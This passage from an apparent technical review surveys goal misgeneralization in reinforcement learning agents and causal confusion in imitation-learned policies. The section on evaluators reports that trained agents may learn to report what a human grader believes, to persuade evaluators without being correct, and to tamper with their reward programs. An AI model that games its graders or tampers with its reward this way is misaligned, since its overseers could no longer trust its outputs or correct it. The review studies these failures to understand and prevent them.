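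An agent can use a proxy as evidence without pursuing it as a goal. Suppose the CoinRun agent could see only a few steps ahead and the coin was nearly always at the end of the level. An agent whose goal was the coin would run right, and so would one whose goal was the end of the level. Their behaviour would differ only when a coin came into view along the way and the first agent stopped for it. Restricting the agent to causal features would be the wrong remedy here because it would remove the best evidence of where the coin is. But keeping that evidence makes it harder to infer the agent's goal from its behaviour.

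The causal proposal faces a more awkward problem because reinforcement learning usually trains agents on the total reward that follows their actions, which has more causes than the immediate reward. In CoinRun's original levels, moving right causes reward because it brings the agent to the coin. An experimenter who made the agent move left instead would see the reward disappear. "Moving right leads to reward" is therefore a correct causal belief about those levels. It stops being true when the coin's position changes, because whether moving right brings the agent to the coin depends on where the coin is.

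So the agent needs to learn the causes of success in enough detail. If it had learned that moving right leads to touching the coin, and that touching the coin leads to the reward, it could work out what to do when moving right no longer led to the coin. It couldn't work this out if it had learned only that moving right causes success.

### When the grader is the cause of the reward

The chain doesn't end at the coin. Something has to register that the agent touched it and issue the reward. In CoinRun this is a few lines of code, but for many tasks it is a person's judgement:

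```
touching the coin ───► game program ─────────► reward
correct answer ──────► evaluator's judgement ─► reward
```

In the benchmarks' terms, the causal parent of the reward is the evaluator's judgement, and correctness affects the reward only through that judgement. A learner that correctly identifies the direct cause of its reward will therefore find the evaluator's approval, which is not what the designers wanted.

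Friedl and colleagues use the example of an agent that labels computer code as correct or faulty and earns reward when a human engineer's verdict agrees. Suppose, with invented figures, that the engineer is always right about simple code but right only 60% of the time about code with subtle faults. A true label then earns the reward every time on simple code but only 60% of the time on code with subtle faults, while a label that matches the engineer's verdict earns it every time on both. A method that looks for an invariant relation across the two kinds of code will therefore keep "matches the engineer" and discard "is true", producing the wrong goal even though it worked as intended.

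Leaving out the difficult code doesn't solve the problem. The engineer's verdict and the truth then agree throughout training, and the agent could learn to predict either one. Friedl and colleagues prove both halves of this dilemma:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal for the training reward in all circumstances will report what the evaluator believes.
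- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favour one optimal agent over another may produce either an honest agent or one that reports what the evaluator would believe.

In the first case the training reward is wrong, so only the second case is goal misgeneralization as defined here. But a wrong reward also limits what varied training can achieve. Moving the coin helps in CoinRun because touching it still earns the reward, but adding harder code helps only if somebody can grade it correctly.

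Some evidence suggests that feedback can have this effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at being right. The experiment doesn't show whether the systems had approval as a goal, which would take more specific tests. Using a reward model learned from human preferences adds another step, which introduces its own errors.

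An agent might also interfere directly with the grading process. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the reward function as an object in the world, such as a computer program. A reward-maximizing agent may have an incentive to alter it. The paper compares such tampering to experiments in which researchers put electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains. An agent needs an accurate causal model to recognize that it can tamper with its reward, so better causal learning could make the problem worse.

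The size of the problem depends on the grader. The CoinRun agent can't access the program that computes its reward, and the program always detects correctly whether the agent has touched the coin, so aiming for the reward and aiming for the coin lead to the same behaviour. The behaviours can differ when the grader can be fooled or altered. Friedl and colleagues also restrict their impossibility result to training that depends only on an agent's behaviour and has no preference among equally capable agents. The result may not apply to a method that examines the agent's internal workings or is biased towards honest answers.

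## Which goals agents learn in reinforcement learning experiments

In CoinRun and similar games, the program that issues the reward makes no mistakes, so experiments can isolate which goal an agent learns when the reward is correct but a proxy predicts it just as well. Agents have mostly learned the proxy when it always coincided with the intended goal in training. They have mostly learned the intended goal when the two differed often enough during training, though the frequency required has varied a lot between tasks.

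### The founding experiments

Langosco and colleagues ran the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in four tasks adapted from Procgen, a collection of simple video games with automatically generated levels. They typically trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, using only the screen's pixels as input.

The researchers also trained CoinRun agents with the coin moved to a random place in some levels. When just 2% of the training levels had a moved coin, the agents became much less likely to run past the coin in the test, and larger shares helped more. An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes hit it by accident, so the researchers also measured how often agents missed an invisible coin. Even agents that had never trained with a moved coin missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one, so seeing the coin may have influenced them slightly.

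The second task was a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner.

In another maze experiment, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line, which appeared in random places so that position could not serve as a proxy. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, generalizing by colour rather than shape. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the designers wanted, because the training reward did not specify whether a red line should count.

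In the last task, agents had to collect keys to open chests, and they were rewarded only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. The agents then made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although they needed only half of the keys. Some spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory.

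Langosco and colleagues also looked inside the CoinRun agent, which has a critic that estimates future reward and an actor that chooses the moves. During training, the actor learns from the critic's estimates. On 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no measurable difference to them.

They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. This complicates proposals that rely on learning what causes the reward, because an actor could pursue a proxy even if the critic's estimates were correct.

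### Replication and a remedy that asks a person

Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and averaged the results over 10 training runs. Agents trained with the coin at the end earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so they were collecting it by accident. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was. This is stronger evidence of generalization than the 2% result because most of the test positions were outside the training range.

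Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to correct an agent's goal in *CoinRun* without giving it any reward in new levels where the coin had moved. Their method, ACE, compares training images, labelled by whether they earned a reward, with unlabelled images from 50 of the new levels. It then produces two candidate reward functions that both fit the training data. One rewarded reaching the coin, and the other rewarded reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person looks at a typical image for each function and picks the intended one, and the agent trains on that function for another 100,000 steps in the new levels.

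| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidate goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.7% |

The rates in the first two rows are high because the coin is often on the way to the end. It is hard to tell how many of ACE's remaining misses come from pursuing the wrong goal and how many from monsters and lava, because there is no score for an agent trained on the true reward in these levels. ACE is also a proprietary product of a company that employs some of the researchers, so outsiders can't easily check how it finds its candidates.

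The training levels could not show which goal was right, so ACE identified where the two goals disagree and a person supplied the missing information. The method needs access to the new levels before the agent acts in them, which real deployments may not allow.

### Why an imperfect proxy can survive

In a variation on the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied its size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But Langosco and colleagues were somewhat surprised that agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

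In the earlier linear example, the best predictor ignored the proxy if the proxy was slightly noisy and the cause was fully visible. That result describes the exact optimum on data where the proxy sometimes fails. Training in the maze may not have reached the optimum, and the proxy may never have failed in the training data, so the maze contradicts the result only if it is read as a general prediction about trained agents.

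Training may have stopped short of the optimum because pursuing the proxy reduced reward so little. These agents discounted future reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so an agent that took 10 extra steps to reach the cheese because it walked to the corner first would lose only about 1% of its reward.

An agent could also learn a broader proxy, which is to go straight to the cheese when it is in the upper right region and head for that region otherwise. This policy works perfectly in every training maze, whatever the size of the region, and goes wrong only when the cheese is outside it. Moving the cheese within the region shows that the exact corner doesn't matter, but doesn't rule out that the region matters.

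The CoinRun agents trained with coins in the last fifth of the level had the same gap in their training data, yet they learned to find coins elsewhere. The two experiments used different games, algorithms and networks, so it isn't clear which of these differences caused the different results. Partial variation can be enough to teach the intended goal, but it isn't reliable.

Shah and colleagues describe a clearer case of a proxy persisting despite evidence against it. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. Picking up a shield earns nothing. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around, so collecting shields was useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters early but kept collecting shields, and collected fewer apples as a result.

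Apples always earned a point and shields never did, so the training data were enough to identify the cause of the reward. But an agent that preferred shields would still have scored well in the first 25 steps, so training did little to correct that preference. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200 steps. Enough data to identify the cause of the reward was therefore not sufficient, and training also had to include situations in which acting on the proxy lowered the agent's score.

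### Varied training as an experiment

Moving the coin is an intervention in the causal sense because the programmer sets its position from outside without changing the reward rule. This separates two possible causes of reward that previously always occurred together. Ordinary reinforcement learning then favours policies that go to the coin, once running past it loses the agent enough reward.

*Which* features vary matters more than how much the levels vary overall. The 100,000 original CoinRun levels had different platforms, obstacles and enemies, but the coin was always at the end. A designer who knows the proxy can easily separate it from the goal in training. It is harder to know which of the many things that stay constant in training will matter later. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the Covid-19 pandemic that learns to book restaurants because its user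 always met friends there. Its designers would not have thought to include a pandemic in its training.

They also describe an unplanned case. An agent in a 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and a partner that knew the order often accompanied it in training. When researchers replaced the partner with one that always went the wrong way, the agent followed it and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent could observe its negative rewards throughout. Training with a wider range of partners is an obvious remedy only once someone has noticed the problem.

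### Searching for the levels that expose a proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how to find distinguishing levels automatically, without anyone knowing the proxy in advance.

Ordinary training can miss the problem. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner gets the best possible return in those mazes and loses at most 1 in each of the others, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best. If training accepts any policy within a tolerance of 0.02 of the best average, it can accept this one. This is possible because, as in the theorem described earlier, the mazes that expose the proxy are rarer than the tolerance.

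Minimax regret training avoids teaching the agent to seek the corner instead of the cheese, because an adversary keeps choosing the levels where the agent's regret, or shortfall from the best possible return, is largest. If the agent always went to the corner, the adversary would pick only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, however rare those were among the original levels.

Minimizing worst-case regret provably works. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within 0.02 of zero, the agent's regret is at most 0.02 for every mix of levels, including the mix it meets after deployment. Conversely, any policy within 0.02 of the best return for every possible mix must approximately minimize worst-case regret.

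The guarantee weakens in proportion to how much regret the adversary fails to find. It also weakens if the agent sees only part of the level. Suppose an agent can't avoid a regret of 0.3 on some levels because it lacks the information to play them well. If the adversary keeps choosing those levels, the agent has no incentive to reduce a regret of 0.2 on the levels where its goal is wrong.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds:

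- In "cheese in the corner", a mouse looks for cheese that is normally in the top left corner of a maze.
- In "cheese on a dish", the cheese is normally on a dish, and the proxy is to reach the dish.
- In "keys and chests", levels normally have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in 10, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. For comparison, they also trained some agents without any distinguishing levels and others only on distinguishing levels.

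In the corner maze and in keys and chests, agents trained on a fixed mix of levels pursued the proxy unless about 10% or more of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish environment, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% that sufficed in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

Two methods approximated the adversary. One stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them again. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored levels. Both usually increased the share of distinguishing levels in training, and they often taught the right goal when training on the fixed mix did not. In the corner maze, every version succeeded when 1% of the original levels were distinguishing. Agents that partly succeeded found the cheese in some parts of the maze but not in others, much like the agents whose location proxy faded gradually.

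Estimating regret requires the best possible return on a level. The researchers could calculate this exactly in their small mazes, and ACCEL with exact values worked in all three tasks at every share above zero. A more realistic estimate uses the best return the agent has achieved on the level. In keys and chests, this made ACCEL perform worse than the fixed mix. Agents rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests, so the best recorded return was too low, and so was the estimated regret on the levels that would have exposed the proxy.

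The methods also became less reliable as distinguishing levels became rarer. An adversary that only replays levels can't replay one it hasn't encountered, and in the main experiments ACCEL's changes never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed such changes, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even if the original mix contained no distinguishing levels. So the adversary can find the intervention it needs, but only if the designer has made it possible.

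### What agents pursue when the data leave a choice

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young studied which features agents pursue after training. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in small mazes. Twelve agents trained on a single object, and the other 96 then trained on a second goal. Brown and Young tested each agent for 100 episodes in each of 276 environments, one for every pair of 24 objects. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that never appeared in training.

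The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, using three quarters of the pairs. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. This figure covers a larger set of nearly 300 agents, some of which had also trained with a distracting object in the maze. Training had not required consistent choices between unfamiliar objects, so the consistency is some evidence that the agents had something like a goal.

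Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, which is the reverse of the result with the yellow gem and the red line. This suggests that neither preference is a general rule, and that both depend on the network and the particular images. Crosses had the strongest effect of any feature. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

Brown and Young fitted a simple model to these preferences, in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on an object raises the value of both features, but it raises the more noticeable one faster. With their fitted numbers and all values starting at zero, the shape gets about two thirds of the value learned from training on a red cross, and about 87% for a black cross. In the earlier linear example, measuring the proxy in different units likewise gave it more weight. How much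 value a feature gets depends on how easily the network learns it, regardless of what the designers intended.

Goals from early training also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second round of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. For instance, an agent that had already learned to pursue red objects learned much less about crosses from training on a red cross. The order of training clearly mattered in such cases, though a version of the model that ignored order fitted the data almost as well overall.

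Because of this persistence, varied training may not remove a proxy that an agent has already learned if the new levels don't penalize it. The proxy may also slow learning of the intended goal. The experiments didn't test whether levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal work better early or late in training. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one algorithm and a single training run per agent.

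### Giving agents causal features or causal models

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct counterpart to the benchmark experiments. The experiment used CartPole, a standard task in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced. Four inputs describe the cart and the pole. The researchers added eight inputs that indicated the best action in training but became pure noise in the test. One agent received all 12 inputs, and the other received only the original four.

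| Version of the task | Four causal inputs, training → test | All 12 inputs, training → test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard pole | 500 → 500 | 416 → 15 |
| Longer pole | 487 → 487 | 460 → 23 |
| Heavier pole | 346 → 347 | 490 → 14 |

The shift was nearly the best case for the causal inputs, because it destroyed every non-causal input and left the causal ones untouched. The researchers also told the agent which inputs were causal. The results confirm that the advantage of causal inputs under extreme shifts carries over to reinforcement learning, but they don't show how common such shifts are or whether an agent could find the causal inputs by itself.

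With the heavier pole, leaving out the extra inputs lowered the training score. The causal agent scored 346, while the agent that used the extra inputs scored 490. The four real inputs describe the cart and pole completely, so the extra ones probably helped by making the task easier to learn. If the extra inputs failed in fewer than about 30% of episodes, the agent that used them would still have the higher average score. With the other two poles, the causal agent did better even when nothing changed from training.

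In another experiment by da Costa Cunha and colleagues, agents that used a non-causal input earned about 65% more reward, averaged over three similar tasks. In one of these tasks, an agent chooses a dose for patients whose sensitivity to the drug it can't observe. It can observe another input that correlates with sensitivity but has no effect on the outcome. As with the health surveys, the non-causal input was valuable because it correlated with a cause that was missing from the inputs.

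*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, which is to give the agent a causal model of its world. The paper was motivated by a failure in the video game Pong. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so trained agents learn to judge the ball's height from the paddle. If the opponent becomes invisible, the agents miss the ball more often, even though they can still see it. This is arguably a failure of capability, because the agents don't competently pursue another goal.

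COMET reads a game's memory and searches for equations that describe how each object moves. In Pong, it correctly identified the variables for the ball's speed and position. But its equation for the opponent's paddle had the paddle moving at the ball's speed, which is nearly always true. The actual rule, that the paddle moves towards the ball, is more complicated, and the search is biased towards simple equations. Even with access to the program's memory, COMET produced a wrong rule because of a correlation much like the one that misled the agents.

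Dillies and colleagues suggest changing the ball's speed in memory to see whether the paddle's speed changes with it, or asking a language model which rule makes more sense. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) likewise holds that identifying a true causal world model requires understanding interventions. Dillies and colleagues did not train any agent on COMET's models, so their experiment doesn't show whether a better model would have changed an agent's behaviour. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* reports more consistent answers to what-if questions, but answering them well doesn't determine what an agent will pursue.

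### Whether causes help and whether agents can find them

The experiments give little reason to doubt that learning causal structure would help prevent goal misgeneralization. Once the coin was away from the end of the level in enough of the training levels, agents mostly went for the coin, as an agent that had learned the cause of its reward would. But nobody checked what these agents had learned about causes. In the 2% experiment, the test levels resembled some of the training levels, so the agents may not have had to generalize much. The agents trained with coins in the last fifth of the level are better evidence, because they succeeded with coins in positions they had never trained on.

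The strongest evidence for that view is the mismatch between actor and critic in CoinRun. One part of an agent can represent the reward correctly while another part chooses the actions, so causal knowledge would help only if training also made the agent act on it. Monster Gridworld also supports this view, since its agents had the data to learn what earned a reward but still acted out of habit.

Where designers can change the environment and the reward stays correct, ordinary training on varied levels has worked without any special causal method. The view that causal structure would help but available methods can't find it is therefore too pessimistic in those cases. It does hold for methods that learn only from the original levels, where nothing distinguishes the coin from the end of the level. None of these experiments applied invariant risk minimization or a similar method to an agent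 with a misgeneralized goal, although Langosco and colleagues had suggested it, so the closest evidence about those methods is still their poor results on tabular data and images.

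## Causal confusion in agents that imitate demonstrations

An agent that learns by imitation has only recordings of what an expert demonstrator saw and did, with no reward. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a model to predict the expert's action from what the expert saw. Extra inputs often do harm in imitation, even though behavioural cloning is ordinary prediction, where the benchmark results suggest they should help.

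*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A cloned policy whose input includes both the road and the dashboard can predict the expert's braking from the light. When the policy is driving, however, the light comes on only after the policy has braked, so a policy that brakes only when the light is on never starts to brake. If the designers cover the dashboard, the policy has to learn to brake for pedestrians ahead, and it drives well.

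A policy that receives its own past actions as input can go wrong even without a brake light. Suppose a driver makes ten decisions a second and brakes for 3 seconds in every 30. The driver's action changes only twice in 300 decisions, so a policy that always repeats the driver's previous action is right 99.3% of the time. But if that policy controls the car and its first action is not to brake, it never brakes. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

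### Policies with and without the previous action

De Haan and colleagues tested for causal confusion in five simulated tasks. In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and in Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward. The other three were the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown.

Each task had two policies, trained on the same demonstrations with identical networks. One policy also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or, in the games, as a symbol drawn on the screen. The other received random noise in place of the extra number or, in the games, the unchanged screen.

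Both policies predicted the expert's actions in held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. As the number of demonstrations grew, the policy that wasn't given the previous action approached the expert's score. The policy that was given it either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never did. In Pong, this second policy predicted the expert better but played worse, so a developer who compared the two on held-out demonstrations would have chosen the weaker player.

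The researchers added this misleading input themselves, but they also cite a case where a natural choice of inputs included a misleading one. Wang and colleagues trained driving policies, with and without the car's past positions as input, in a simulator based on the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

| Inputs | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
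| With past positions | 0.834 | 144.9 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 269.0 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy that knew the past positions predicted the expert better but had about twice as many collisions.

### Finding the right inputs by experiment

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train policies for every possible set of causes and then find out which one works. If there are n inputs and each either does or doesn't influence the expert, there are 2ⁿ candidate causal graphs. A list G of n zeros and ones describes each graph. During training, the method draws a random G for each example, sets the inputs marked 0 to zero, and gives the network both the remaining inputs and G itself:

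π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

Here ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A single network can then act as any of the 2ⁿ policies, depending on which G it receives.

The method can then choose among the graphs in two ways. In one, the agent picks a graph, acts on it for a whole episode and records the total reward. A linear regression on these results gives each input a weight, and the agent tries graphs with high total weights more often. Thirty inputs allow about a billion graphs, but the regression estimates only one weight per input and a constant.

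The other way is to collect situations in which the candidate policies disagree most, ask the expert what to do in each, and select the graph whose policy agrees best with the answers.

On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial episodes were enough to identify the correct causes and bring the score close to that of the policy without the previous action. An alternative method, which learns to match the expert's behaviour through trial and error, needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. In the games, the researchers first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which lowered the scores somewhat. Trial runs then recovered all of the score lost to causal confusion in Pong and UpNDown, and much of it in Enduro.

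Expert queries closed only part of the gap on MountainCar and Hopper, and didn't work in the games. They still required far less expert input than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels the situations the learner gets into. DAgger needed hundreds of labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar scores.

The method needs inputs that separate the causes from everything else. Mixing MountainCar's three inputs together by a random rotation lowered the score after 20 expert queries from −140 to −165 (closer to zero is better). With trial runs, it lowered the score from −137 to −145.

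Recordings alone were not enough to identify the causes, so somebody had to intervene to find them, as in CoinRun. A standard test measures how much information an input adds about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. In MountainCar, the two true causes added only 0.013 and 0.019 bits, while the misleading input added 0.027. The true causes looked irrelevant because the car's current state follows almost entirely from its previous state and action.

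### Feedback from the policy's own actions

A model's predictions don't affect whether high blood pressure accompanies diabetes, but a policy's previous action comes from the policy itself. In the demonstrations, previous braking is correlated with a reason to brake because an expert was driving. After deployment, the policy may have braked without a reason. One mistake is enough to break the correlation, even on a familiar road, and that mistake then becomes an input to the next decision.

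The non-causal features in the benchmarks mostly stayed useful, but a policy that can see traces of its own actions makes those traces misleading simply by acting. The imitation experiments therefore give the causal proposal some of the support it lacked on survey data. That support is limited because the remaining inputs in de Haan and colleagues' tasks contained nearly everything the policy needed, so leaving out the previous action did little harm to performance.

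In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) agree that feedback causes the failures but dispute that the problem is causal. In these tasks the learner sees everything the expert's decision depends on, so no hidden factor distorts the relation between situation and action. With enough varied data and a flexible enough model, plain cloning would learn to ignore the previous action, just as least squares ignored the symptom in the earlier example with no missing causes.

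They attribute the problem to covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right action for each input stays the same. This does little harm if a model is accurate on every input, but cloned policies make most of their mistakes in situations that are rare in the demonstrations. In the braking example, the combination "pedestrian ahead, not braking yet" comes up once in 300 decisions, and it is the combination where a mistake is dangerous.

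One mistake can also lead to more. Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each of 100 steps. If it always recovers, it makes 0.1 mistakes per run on average. If the first mistake takes it into unfamiliar situations where it gets everything wrong, it makes about 5. In general, a cloned policy with error rate ε can make up to about T²ε mistakes in T steps, compared with Tε for one that recovers.

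The remedy, according to Spencer and colleagues, depends on what the demonstrations cover:

- If the model can reproduce the expert's policy exactly, collecting more data is enough.
- If it can't, but the expert sometimes visits every situation the learner will reach, a simulator can show which situations the learner reaches most. Training can then give those demonstrations more weight.
- If the expert never visits some of those situations, the learner needs further help from the expert, as in DAgger.

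They also reran cloning on common test tasks with 25 demonstrations each, with and without the previous action. These are some of the average scores (higher is better):

| Task | Expert | Without previous action | With previous action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 | −78.4 | −80.0 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |

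On MountainCar, where de Haan and colleagues had found a clear effect, giving the agent its previous action did no harm. On Ant and Walker2d, scores fell by 13% and 17%, but they varied so much that the drops could be due to chance. The reruns support the view that better training can remove much of the problem in simple tasks. They don't test the proposed reweighting, because plain cloning did so well that there was almost no room for improvement.

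If Spencer and colleagues are right, the policy needs more examples of the rare situations in which copying fails, and nobody has to work out a causal graph. The CoinRun agents similarly needed levels with a moved coin.

### Remedies compared with more data

Several later methods aim to stop the copying without more help from the expert. The copycat paper uses a second network to remove information about the previous action from the internal representation the policy is trained on. This method beat plain cloning, but Spencer and colleagues point out that the same model without the removal step often did about as well as DAgger. Some of the gain may therefore have come from a better network.

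In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the starting state of each demonstration and use the results to decide which inputs to hide. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a true cause. They apply it to only two simple control tasks.

Hiding one input may only shift the problem to another. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone policy that copied its last velocity command. When the researchers withheld the command, the policy relied instead on the drone's measured velocity, which contains much the same information. Designers can't simply remove the measured velocity too, because a drone can't easily do without it.

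Other tasks require robots to remember what they have observed or done. *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied robots that have to remember, for example, which drawers they have already searched. Across four real-world tasks, policies that saw only the current images succeeded in 14.4% of trials on average. Adding a series of past images lowered the average to 12.8%. Some of the policies given past images made the motions of dropping marshmallows into a bowl with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration.

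The paper's own method keeps the current images and a few key moments, such as when a drawer opened. A vision-language model (a model trained on images and text) selects these moments. This raised the average to 53.6%, compared with 31.8% for the best competing method. The selected moments look much the same whether or not the robot fumbled in between, so the policy receives fewer histories unlike those in its training data.

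One of their experiments is a warning for the causal proposal. A simulated robot had to enter a password, so it needed to know how many buttons it had already pressed. The researchers trained the network to report that number as well as to act. Its accuracy in reporting the number improved on unseen expert recordings but fell from 86% to 18% on the policy's own runs, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. Although the network was explicitly trained to report the right variable, it seems to have learned to recognize it by cues that held only in the demonstrations.

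In at least one task, enough extra data can work as well as the remedy. When a robot had to swap mugs at a coffee machine, extra demonstrations at first made the policy with plain history worse, but with enough of them it matched the key-moment method. This evidence suggests that the remedy mainly reduces the amount of data needed. Mark and colleagues made the comparison on this task only, and collecting enough demonstrations may be impractical for some tasks.

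### Shortcuts in large robot and driving policies

Pretraining on large amounts of images and text seems to reduce the harm that past observations do to a policy. Jang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContextVLA*, compared policies given one frame with policies given eight. On a simulated assembly task, the extra frames made a conventional policy much worse but did not hurt two policies built on pretrained vision-language models. With the extra frames, the success rate of one of these, π0, rose from 41.8% to 47.8% on a set of simulated tasks and from 25% to 55% on a real task, moving a cube to another plate and back. They traced the benefit to the vision-language model by starting the same design from different pretrained parts.

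Large policies still take other shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo et al., 2025) examined policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes from many laboratories. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, three such policies went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task that appears only in a different part of the training data.

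A robot that picks up the wrong object is a closer match to goal misgeneralization than the copycat problem is, because the robot may be using its skills well for the wrong task. In the copycat problem, a car that never brakes has failed at driving. The robot's demonstrations were correct, but the background or camera angle predicted the task as well as the instruction did.

The cause lies in how the collection was put together. Each laboratory filmed its own few tasks in its own few settings. Xing and colleagues measure how strongly an irrelevant factor, such as the viewpoint, predicts a relevant one, such as the target object. For two datasets that share no viewpoints and no objects, the measure is

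I = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of viewpoints and objects within each dataset, in bits. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one object, C is 0 and I is 1, so the viewpoint reveals the object completely. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common objects in each, C is 8 and I falls to 1/3. Adding more episodes of the same kind leaves C unchanged, so it doesn't weaken the shortcut.

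They confirmed this on a real robot arm by training π0 further on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own viewpoint and its own target object. When they paired the instruction from one set with the viewpoint from the other, the robot usually followed the viewpoint.

| Training data | Degree of shortcut use | Success on new combinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two separate sets | 0.6 | 20% |
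| Plus a third object, filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| Plus artificial images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object worked much like moving the coin in CoinRun, because it showed that the viewpoint didn't determine the task. The extra demonstrations didn't include the test combinations, so the robot had learned something more general. The wrong kind of variety made generalization worse. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, another policy's success on new combinations dropped to zero.

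Driving policies have a similar weakness. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that a policy can score competitively on driving tests using only the car's own state and navigation instructions, with no view of the road. It also cites a benchmark on which driving models' accuracy on causal questions was unrelated to how well they predicted the car's path. As with the actor and critic in CoinRun, a system can have causal knowledge that doesn't guide its actions.

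Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) tested planners for copying in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* by taking one-second histories from real traffic recordings and giving the car several destinations for each. A planner that merely continues its past motion can't reach all of them. They report that adding reinforcement learning to imitation made the planner safer and more adaptable than imitation alone. On data collection, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a study in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones.

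Scale reduces causal confusion when it brings useful pretraining or situations in which the policy's shortcut fails. Adding demonstrations with the same correlations does not train the policy to stop using it.

### What the expert knew and the learner doesn't

Spencer and colleagues assume in their argument that the learner sees everything the expert used. They accept that if it doesn't, cloning can fail even with unlimited data. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a driver who slows down on seeing the tail light of the car in front, but the imitator's inputs don't include the tail light.

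The unseen tail light is another unrecorded cause. The driver's previous braking carries information about the light, like a symptom in the survey data, so training favours using it. The result differs after deployment, because the previous action is then the policy's own and carries no such information. Hiding that action stops the policy from copying it but doesn't reveal the tail light. If the driver brakes 10% of the time and nothing else in view indicates when, a cloned policy can only brake at random 10% of the time.

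*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows how a model can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence. One of two boxes contains a prize, and an expert who knows which one always opens it. A model trained on recordings of the expert has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. But in the recordings, the chosen box always contained the prize. Once the model has chosen, it therefore predicts with certainty that its box contains the prize, although the correct probability is still one half.

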